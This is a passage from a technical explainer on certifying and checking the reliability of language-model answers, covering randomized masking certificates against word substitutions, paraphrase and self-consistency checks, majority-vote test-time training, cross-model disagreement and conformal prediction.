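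The proof works because, when the noise is much larger than the change, most noisy copies of one image could almost as easily have come from the other. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier consistent with p_A and p_B would lose the most votes when the image changes. R is the distance within which even that classifier keeps its answer. They also prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot justify a larger radius.

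The user has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the certificate can fail with a small probability, which the researchers set at 0.1%. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and another 100,000 to bound its probability, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet images. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies; the researchers apply Hung and Fithian's test to the votes, and the classifier abstains when the test fails.

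### The proof for hidden words

Numerical noise can't be added to words, so text needs a different kind of noise. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hid most of an image's pixels at random instead of adding numerical noise to them, and their argument applies directly to words.

Take a text of L words and a second version that differs from it in d places. The procedure picks k positions at random, hides the words everywhere else and has the model answer from the k that remain. Imagine that it picks the same positions in both versions. If none of the changed words is visible, the two masked copies are identical, so the model gives each answer with the same probability to both. The vote shares of the two versions can therefore differ only because of copies in which at least one changed word is visible. Of the C(L, k) ways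 to choose k positions out of L, C(L−d, k) avoid all the changed words. The proportion of copies that show a changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(L−d, k) / C(L, k)

No answer's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, whatever the new words are. An answer whose share exceeds one half by more than Δ therefore keeps its majority after any change to d words.

For a text of 50 words with 5 visible and 2 changed, the chance that both changed words are hidden is (45/50) × (44/49) = 0.81. Δ is therefore about 0.19, and a share above 0.69 is enough. To show with 95% confidence that the true share exceeds 0.69, the user needs 78 votes out of 100 copies, or 717 out of 1,000, for an answer named beforehand.

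An answer with a smaller share can also qualify if every other answer's share is much lower. In the worst case, the leader's share falls by Δ and the runner-up's rises by Δ, so a margin above 2Δ, here 0.38, is enough. For example, an answer with 60% of the votes qualifies if its closest rival has 10%. This test requires the user to have bounds that hold for all the shares at once.

The number of visible words determines how much the method can certify. The table gives the share an answer needs in a 50-word text.

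| Words changed | 5 words visible | 10 words visible | 25 words visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | impossible |
| 2 | 69.2% | 86.3% | impossible |
| 3 | 77.6% | 99.6% | impossible |
| 6 | 98.7% | impossible | impossible |

With half the words visible, even a unanimous vote certifies nothing, because a single changed word appears in half the copies. Protecting against two changed words requires hiding at least 36 of the 50. A reader can often tell from five or ten words whether a news item is about sport, but five words of Henry's problem are not enough to solve it.

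### Results with language models

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, brought the method to text under the name RanMASK. They trained RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text, on masked examples, and used 6,000 masked copies per text. On AG News, a set of news items to be sorted into four topics, they hid 90% of the words and certified more than half of the texts against any change to five words. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be rated positive or negative, the equivalent figure was two words.

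Hiding more words gave stronger protection but lowered accuracy. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 30% hidden to 83.3% with 70% hidden. With 90% hidden, the model did no better than chance on SST-2, because the few words that carry the sentiment were usually among those hidden.

These radii come from a weaker bound than the one above. Zeng and colleagues point out that an answer can lose only the votes it had from copies that show a changed word, so they multiply Δ by β, the answer's share among those copies. That step is valid, but β depends on which words change. They estimate β for randomly chosen positions, where it is close to the answer's overall share, and then use the overall share instead. In the 50-word example, multiplying Δ by the overall share lowers the required share from 0.69 to 0.62.

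An attacker would choose which positions to change, rather than pick them at random. Suppose the model labels 65% of the copies of a review "positive", which passes the lower threshold, and that these include all of the 19% of copies that show at least one of two words of praise. Replacing those two words can change the label on all of those copies, leaving only 46% "positive". The published radii may therefore be too large. Setting β to 1 restores the proof.

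The researchers could retrain RoBERTa to cope with masked text, but users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, have the model fill in the hidden words before it answers. The masking argument still holds because the model fills the gaps using only the visible words, so identical masked copies lead to the same answers with the same probabilities. With Alpaca, an open model from 2023, and up to 5% of the words changed, the share of texts that were both correctly classified and certified was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. Both sets of figures use the shortcut for β.

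When masking leaves too few words, the model's guesses at the missing ones can change the meaning of the text. In a later version, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore delete the gaps instead of filling them once the masking rate reaches 60%. They name running time as the method's main limitation, since filling the gaps adds a model call for every copy.

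*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, so the model is needed only for the answers. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 altered copies, keeps those in the largest group of similar meaning and takes a vote among the answers. This was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising. The table shows the average number of word changes each method certified with ChatGPT-3.5, with the same shortening step for all three.

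| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's figures are better read as estimates than as certificates. Its proof requires two versions of a text to produce identical copies whenever the changed words are among those replaced. But the replacements are synonyms of the words they replace, so a changed word still affects the copy after it is replaced. The bound also applies to the vote over all copies, while CluCERT counts only those in the largest group. Finally, the radius refers to the shortened text, and one changed word in the original could lead the model to keep different words, which may amount to several changes.

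### Added and missing words

Masking leaves the number of words unchanged, so its proof doesn't cover a rewording that is longer or shorter. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead, so texts of different lengths can produce the same shorter text, and its guarantee covers insertions, deletions and replacements. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.9 and someone inserts two words into the question. Both inserted words disappear in 81% of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original question. An answer therefore keeps at least 81% of its original share, so it keeps its majority if that share was above 0.62. For two replaced words, Δ is 0.19, as in the masking example.

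In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger proportion of the words in longer texts, which can lose more without becoming unreadable. This makes the proof harder because inserting a word changes the text's length, and therefore its deletion rate, so they have to compare vote shares under two rates. They tested the method with RoBERTa on four tasks, including detecting spam and rating film reviews, using 5,000 copies of each text. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

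### Small changes and changes of meaning

All these proofs measure a change by the number of edited words, which is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. Changing 15 to 20 in Henry's problem is a single edit. If a sound certificate guarantees that no one-word change can alter the answer 25, the smoothed system will also answer 25 to the altered problem, where the right answer is 20. A large radius is therefore a defect for arithmetic. If CluCERT's average of 1.16 words on GSM8K were proven, the system would give the same answer to many of these problems even after one of the numbers changed.

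Ordinary paraphrases, however, often lie far outside the radius. Turning "15 miles before the end" into "at mile 45" takes five edits. "Is 3691 a prime number?" and "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" share only the number. A radius of one or two words therefore covers neither paraphrase.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system. If a user sends Henry's full problem to the model and gets 25, the certificate doesn't cover that answer, because it is about votes over masked copies, which might favour another answer. To get the guarantee, the user has to smooth every question, which takes hundreds or thousands of model calls each time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input and calls this impractical for large models. Its own certificates need fewer, but they cover changes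 to an image and not to the accompanying text. Cohen and colleagues also note that an attacker can make the smoothed classifier abstain within the certified radius by pushing the leading class down to just over half the votes, even though that class is still the most probable.

### Checking paraphrases without a bound

Researchers who care about real paraphrases mostly measure consistency directly instead of proving it. *RoParQ* (2025) computes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages these over a dataset and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. An average of 0.125 gives a score of 3, and halving the average adds one point. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't assess an individual answer.

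Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, found that GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, claiming in one answer that 7 and 13 divide it, but correctly said yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" Their method has a model write ten paraphrases of a question, uses a second prompt to check that they are equivalent to the original, discards those that fail, and collects one answer to each of the rest. A language model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair, which avoids the problem with "yes" and "no" described earlier. The score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original, and a score above a preset threshold marks the original answer as a probable error.

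The table compares this score with one based on ten sampled answers to the original question. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Original wording resampled | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 65.9% | 99.4% |
| US senators | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| HotpotQA | 74.2% | 81.3% |
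| Natural Questions | 70.5% | 77.2% |

The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look because every number in the first set is prime and the right answer to every question in the second is "no". A model that answered "yes" to every paraphrased question about primes would expose all the wrong answers in the first set without checking any numbers. The gains of about seven points on the last two sets, which consist of general-knowledge questions with answers checked by hand, better indicate what paraphrasing adds.

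Zhang and colleagues also put the original question and its paraphrases to a second model. With Guanaco-33B as the second model, the figure rose from 81.3% to 88.0% on HotpotQA but fell from 77.2% to 72.7% on Natural Questions. Combining both models' scores gave 87.0% on HotpotQA and 77.2% on Natural Questions. The combined version takes two samples from the second model for each sample from the model under test, in addition to the calls that write and compare the paraphrases. Most of the benefit came from the first five paraphrases.

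SAC3 has no counterpart to Δ. Its threshold of 0.5 is a setting, and no theorem constrains how many wrong answers fall below it or how the model will respond to an eleventh paraphrase. If the model repeats an error under every rewording, the error also gets a perfect consistency score.

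## Whether the favoured answer is the correct one

The usual argument is that when the model's samples agree, the shared answer is probably right. A question like Henry's has only one right answer, but a solution can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers would have scattered.

The certificates for the favoured answer can support the claim that the samples agree, with a bound on the error. Samples from a single question can't test the claim that the model's mistakes scatter across different answers unless someone knows the right answer.

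### When wrong answers scatter

Random slips lead to different wrong answers in different samples. For example, a model that sometimes miscalculates 60 − 20 − 15 might get 24 in one sample, 35 in another and 15 in a third. Other causes of error push every sample towards the same wrong answer.

If the text a model learned from repeats a popular false belief, the model's samples may all repeat it too. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later supervised training introduces, but they test neither explanation.

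Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. The answer to "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" is three if the user wants the days in between, and four if the user wants the difference in dates. A model that always chooses one reading will give the same answer in every sample, and that answer will be wrong for users who meant the other.

Multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong answers, so a model's samples can more easily agree on one. GPQA's wrong options were also written to be plausible. Models can avoid an option for reasons unrelated to its content, too. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15 to 16% of the time, although it was correct for a quarter of the questions, and they kept avoiding it when the options were shuffled. AIME answers can be any integer from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more. Agreement was also more strongly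 correlated with correctness on AIME, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

### The errors that more samples leave behind

Suppose a model gives the correct answer every time on 80% of questions and the same wrong answer every time on 8%. On the remaining 12%, it gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A user draws ten answers per question and accepts the most common answer if it appears at least eight times.

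Fewer than 2% of the scattered questions pass this test, so they add only about 0.2% of all questions to the accepted group. Almost everything else in that group comes from the 80% and the 8%, and about 9% of those answers (8/88) are wrong. Drawing 1,000 answers per question would remove all the scattered questions, but about 9% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Requiring unanimity would not lower that error rate either.

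The test is still useful. If the majority vote is wrong on half of the scattered questions, it is wrong on 14% of all questions, and accepting only high-agreement answers lowers the error rate to about 9%. But the user can't learn this error rate from the samples, because a model that was consistently right on 88% of questions and never consistently wrong would produce the same pattern of agreement.

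### The margin law

Li and Long describe how the number of samples affects a vote's accuracy on a single question. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If Δ is above zero, the correct answer is the favourite, and with b independent samples and m possible answers,

P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) exp(−bΔ²/2)

This is the Hoeffding bound for the favoured answer, applied to questions where that answer is correct. If some wrong answer is instead more probable than the correct one by γ, then

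P(vote is right) ≤ exp(−bγ²/2)

The factor m − 1 is missing because the correct answer can win only if it gets at least as many votes as this rival, however many other answers there are. As with the favoured answer, a Chernoff bound is sharper.

Suppose the correct answer to Henry's problem is 25, and the model answers 40 with probability 0.6, 25 with probability 0.3 and 45 with probability 0.1. A single sample is right 30% of the time. By the Chernoff bound, a vote of 50 samples is right at most 7.1% of the time, and a vote of 100 at most 0.5%. Extra samples therefore reduce the vote's accuracy exponentially. If the probabilities of 25 and 40 were swapped, they would reduce its error at the same rate.

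The average error rate of voting over many questions is at most the share of questions where Δ is zero or negative, plus a term for the other questions that shrinks as b grows. More sampling reduces only the second term.

In Li and Long's test on MATH-500, a wrong answer outvoted the correct one on more than a quarter of the problems for both models. Its support was usually weak, and it received at least six of the nine votes on only 6.2% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wrong answers scattered often enough to make agreement informative about correctness, but strong agreement on a wrong answer was still too common for agreement to be a safe guarantee.

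Li and Long use the margin law to derive the best way to divide a fixed total of samples among questions, assuming that Δ is known. Questions with a large positive Δ need few samples, and those with a negative Δ should get the minimum, because extra votes can't help them. Most of the samples go to questions on which the correct answer has a modest lead. In practice, a user has to estimate the lead from a first batch of votes, which can't show whether the leading answer is correct. With an average of nine samples per question on GSM8K, dividing them by estimated lead produced 42 errors, compared with 44 for an equal division, and used 6% fewer tokens. With an average of five, it did worse than an equal division.

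### Evidence that correct answers agree more

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the claim about scattering into statements that data could refute. They used eight datasets, covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into database queries. For each input they drew 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures, and measured how similar every pair was by the share of words the two had in common. They then tested three statements:

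- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- A correct answer is more similar to the other answers in general than an incorrect answer is.

The average difference had the predicted sign for all three statements on all eight datasets. The last statement is the most useful in practice, because a user can measure an answer's similarity to the others without knowing which are correct. Xiao and colleagues used this similarity as a confidence score. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a score based on the model's token probabilities. On trivia questions the figures were 80% and 74%, and on database queries they were 76% and 62%.

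These figures are averages over many questions, and they partly reflect the difference between easy questions, which produce many similar correct answers, and hard ones. On a question where 29 of 30 answers share an error, the one correct answer is the outlier, and the hypothesis is false for that question even if it holds for the dataset. The models tested were older, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. On two of the three database datasets, the effect was weaker for a model the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. They suggest that fine-tuning may make a model's wrong answers less varied.

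More recent models show a similar pattern. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, including professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration. They counted an answer as highly consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of agreement between the original and altered versions.

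| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |
| Error rate | 5.8% | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were about eight times as high when consistency was low. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would retain 90% of all answers and lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Even so, 60% of all errors were in the high-consistency group. In 78% of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to perfect consistency only reduced consistent wrong answers from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less precise than they would be if every observation were independent.

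### Hard questions and confident models

High agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the questions are hard for the model. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA questions (average agreement of 0.89 vs. 0.82), but its majority vote was right slightly less often (48% vs. 52%). Its agreement was also less correlated with correctness (rank correlation of 0.20 vs. 0.35). When nearly every question gets high agreement, agreement can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Ding notes that training on human feedback can concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but the audit doesn't establish that this was the cause.

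Different runs often reproduced the same errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, although the participants wrote their own prompts. On one question that may be mislabelled, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D, but the answer key lists B.

The audit also found conditions in which agreement worked better. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning, 28% of its high-agreement GPQA answers were wrong, compared with 39% when it answered directly. In the small check on Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation of 0.74, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding also compared agreement with two other confidence scores on GPQA, the model's own rating of its confidence and a score based on the probability it gave to its answer being true. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness but was the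 worst of the three for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, the differences were within the margin of error.

Agreement was most useful for saving computation. Stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% with the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model was less successful. The best such system answered 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone, because the hard questions went to a model that was no better at them.

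Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on individual questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times. A 64-vote majority was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 of the questions and registered them before analysing the other 151, where the figures were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

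These figures mostly reflect how hard the benchmark is for these models. By the margin law, voting lowers accuracy on nearly every question where a wrong answer is the favourite and the correct one sometimes appears. Qwen's 64-vote majority was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so a harm rate of 57% is unsurprising. Average accuracy still rose with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. If the correct answer is not the favourite, its probability is at most 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. With four options, a correct favourite may start at little more than 25% and gain almost 75 points. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66.

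Bahuguna also grouped the questions by agreement. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a useful but weak sign that Qwen's answer was correct, and it was no sign of correctness for Llama. Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing among four options, so we can infer little about more capable models from its results. As in Ding's audit, using agreement reduced the number of samples needed. One rule was to draw eight answers, accept the most common answer if it made up at least 75% of them, and otherwise use the full 64-vote majority. Its accuracy was within 0.15 percentage points of that from always using 64 votes, and it needed 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

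The model's probabilities did not help choose between conflicting answers. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the model typically rated its chosen letter hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next option. Among samples for the same question, it was no more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Bahuguna suggests that the model's reasoning has already settled the answer by the time it writes the letter.

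### Repeated errors and model size

Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors are repeated across samples. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Disagreement between samples therefore becomes a worse way to find the remaining errors, although high-agreement answers don't necessarily become less reliable, because larger models also answer more questions correctly and consistently.

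Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates errors from correct answers. It ranked an error as more suspicious than a correct answer 82 to 92% of the time when the error varied between samples, but only 36 to 54% of the time when the model repeated it. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because an error that is the same in every sample has no entropy. They can fall below 50% because some correct answers vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy than a repeated error.

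*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage applications, used two sets of documents for each question. Models were more likely to get the second version wrong when they had got the first wrong than when they had got it right, by a factor of 3.0 for Mistral, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Gemini. The researchers conclude that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. The ratios show that errors are concentrated on certain questions, but a model that guesses at random on hard questions and answers easy ones correctly would also have a high ratio.

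### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement can also serve as a reward in training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) adapts a model to a set of questions without using their correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and each response that matches the majority answer gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make rewarded responses more likely, and repeats the process. A penalty of strength β discourages large departures from the original model.

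Cordero-Encinar and Duncan work out the best possible outcome of this trade-off for a single question. The probability of every response that ends in the majority answer is multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1))

Exponential tilting divides every other answer's probability by the same denominator, and it always widens the majority answer's lead over the others. The table shows its effect on Henry's problem with β = 0.5, once for a model that favours the correct answer, 25, and once for a model that favours 40.

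| | 25 (correct) | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct favourite, before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Correct favourite, after | 0.945 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Wrong favourite, before | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Wrong favourite, after | 0.062 | 0.917 | 0.021 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. In the second case, training cuts the chance that a single sample is correct from 30% to about 6%. It also makes the wrong answer easier to certify as the favourite. By the rough formula for MMC at ε = 0.05, comparing it with the runner-up takes about 60 draws before training and eight afterwards.

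When most majority answers are correct, the method can bring large gains. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained four models separately on three mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training with the TTRL reward.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.6 → 37.9 | 31.0 → 63.5 | 47.1 → 83.6 |
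| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.1 → 15.8 | 28.1 → 48.4 | 31.4 → 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 24.3 | 31.2 → 53.4 | 59.1 → 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 → 10.0 | 21.8 → 32.3 | 48.2 → 63.7 |

Two rewards of their own, one for a high signal-to-noise ratio and one for low entropy, gave broadly similar results.

Tilting probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. It leaves the favourite unchanged, so it can improve a majority vote only by making the vote more likely to select the existing favourite. Yet after training with the signal-to-noise reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 100-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. All questions share the same model weights, so training on one question can change the favourite on another. The models may also have learned to present their answers in the expected format.

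The same process can destroy accuracy when most majorities are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025 problems, where the majority answer was almost never correct. Agreement rose throughout training to nearly 1, while accuracy fell to zero. Anyone monitoring only agreement would have thought the training was going well.

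*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind such failures. When the majority answer is wrong, training rewards it, so the model gives that answer more often and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The model then produces fewer correct answers from which it could recover. The share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the danger is greatest on the questions where a model most needs to improve. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier remedies treat wrong majorities as a fixed problem and overlook how they get worse during training.

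Drawing more answers before each vote reduces only sampling error. In one experiment with 16, 32 or 64 answers per question, larger numbers made training more stable because the vote more often identified the model's most probable answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the leading answer only if it has a large enough share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This avoids reinforcing weak majorities, many of which are wrong, but a strong systematic error still passes both tests. The tool-verification method instead gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, which adds evidence from outside the model's votes.

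### Asking other models

Another model's answers can also provide outside evidence of whether the favoured answer is correct, though they are not treated here as a standard to reproduce. If one model always answers 40 to Henry's problem and several others answer 25, the disagreement is a sign that 40 may be wrong, which repeated samples from the first model could never provide.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They measure the average similarity in meaning among the target model's own answers, S_own, and between its answers and those of a panel of models, S_cross. The total uncertainty has two parts:

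(1 − S_own) + (S_own − S_cross) = 1 − S_cross

The first part is the disagreement among the target model's own answers. The second is the extra disagreement between its answers and those of other models. If the target always outputs 40, the panel always outputs 25, and the two answers count as completely dissimilar, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. If the whole panel also always outputs 40, both parts are 0.

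The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they used two answers from each model for the total score and ten answers from one model for self-disagreement alone. Averaged over the models, the total score separated right from wrong answers better on every task. The chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one rose by 15 percentage points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

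Disagreement between models was most informative for the answers a model gave most consistently, where self-agreement is least informative. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the other models disagreed noticeably more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Some earlier systems use a second model only when the first disagrees with itself, so they never check the consistent answers, where a systematic error is most likely to go undetected.

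The score can also make a correct answer look doubtful when the target gets a question right that the other models get wrong. Open-ended tasks cause a similar problem, since two good summaries can differ greatly. The score therefore worked best on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right.

Errors that the models share are a more serious problem, because the models then agree and the score does not reveal the error. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that a panel with similar training data or design can underestimate uncertainty. In MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the easiest way to get a suitable panel was to combine models from different companies. The gains were small on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But when the researchers discarded the most uncertain 20% of answers, the remaining answers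 were less accurate with the total score (73.0% correct) than with self-disagreement alone (75.0%). They attribute the small gains to the variety of acceptable answers, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

Models from different companies share errors. Ding found more overlap between the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude than the models' preferences for certain letters would produce. When both models were wrong, Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-4.1's error 67% of the time (31% expected), and Sonnet 4.6 did so 71% of the time (38% expected). The difference for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. In the financial study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess may come from questions that are hard for any model.

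The value of a second opinion depends on this overlap. In the earlier example, 80% of questions had consistent correct answers and 8% had consistent wrong ones. Suppose a second model gets all of the 80% right, and the user accepts an answer only if both models give it. If the second model repeats a tenth of the first model's systematic errors, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it repeats half of them, 4.8% are wrong, which is still about half the 9% error rate of the first model's consistent answers alone.

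Users cannot determine the 8% or the overlap from the models' votes, however many they collect. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of answers before relying on consistency in a new field, to find out how many of the consistent ones are wrong. With suitable sampling, these checks can also support a proven bound on the error rate.

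## Certifying correctness with a small set of checked answers

Suppose a procedure uses only the model's answers to Henry's problem and certifies 25 as correct in a fraction q of runs. Now take another problem where the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities, but the right answer is 40. The procedure has the same information in both cases, so it certifies 25 just as often, and all of these certificates are false. To keep false certification at or below 5% in both cases, q must be at most 5%. A useful certificate of correctness therefore requires information beyond the model's answers.

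Information about which answers are correct can come from a person, an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. If it is easy to check every new answer this way, the user can do so each time. Otherwise, the user can check the model's answers to a limited number of questions, the calibration set, and infer how often the model will be wrong on other questions from the same source. If the calibration set holds a reference model's answers instead, the same calculations certify agreement with that model, not correctness.

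### From ranks to answer sets

Mouzouni has the model answer each calibration question ten times, groups the answers and lists them from most to least frequent. The question's score is the position of the first acceptable answer on the list. If the ten answers to Henry's problem are six 40s, three 25s and one 45, the score is 2 because the correct answer, 25, is second on the list. If none of the ten answers is acceptable, the score is infinite.

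Suppose nine checked questions have scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a new question arrives. If the ten questions are exchangeable, the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are sorted, with ties broken at random. It has an 80% chance of landing in the first eight places, in which case it is no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine checked scores, which is 2. The two most frequent answers to the new question therefore include an acceptable one with probability at least 80%.

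This is split conformal prediction. With n checked questions and a target error rate α, the user takes the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and returns that many answers from the top of the new question's list. The resulting set has a coverage of at least 1 − α.

The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that samples within a question are independent. The user can sample ten continuations of one opening passage if they treat every question, including the new one, the same way. Dependence makes the ranking less reliable, so the sets may have to be larger, but the coverage guarantee holds. The user can also stop sampling early, as long as the decision depends only on the sampled answers and not on the right answer.

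Mouzouni reports that early stopping saved about half of the maximum 20 samples, with almost no change in coverage. The stopping rule is also meant to certify the favoured answer with a 5% error limit. But at that limit, the printed formula does not allow sampling to stop before the twentieth sample, even if all the answers match. The reported savings must therefore come from a looser rule, which leaves coverage intact but does not certify the favoured answer.

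Mouzouni also states that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). This limit holds only if no two scores are equal, but most of these scores are 1. With 500 checked GSM8K questions and a target of 90%, GPT-4.1's most common answer alone was right 95.6% of the time. That exceeds the target by 5.6 percentage points, while the stated limit would be 0.2 points.

### When no sampled answer is acceptable

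A set of sampled answers cannot include a right answer that the model never gave. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4.1 never gave the right option in 20 samples on 15.2% of the test questions. If more than 10% of the calibration scores are infinite, a 90% target gives an infinite threshold, and the guarantee holds only for a set containing every possible answer, sampled or not. Mouzouni instead returned at most two sampled answers per question, and coverage was 83.8%. Elsewhere the paper reports 98.0% coverage for the same model, benchmark and target. Sets of sampled answers could not reach that figure if the questions for which the model never gave the right option were counted as failures.

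In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest target error that sampled answers can support. If 15 of 100 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, their formula gives 15/101, or 14.9%. The exact limit under the ranking rule is 16/101, or 15.8%, because the new question could also have no acceptable sample.

They warn against removing questions that have no acceptable sample from the calibration set. Suppose 15 of 100 calibration questions have none, and a user drops them and builds sets with 90% coverage on the remaining 85. If 15% of new questions also have no acceptable sample, true coverage is about 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

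### The reliability level

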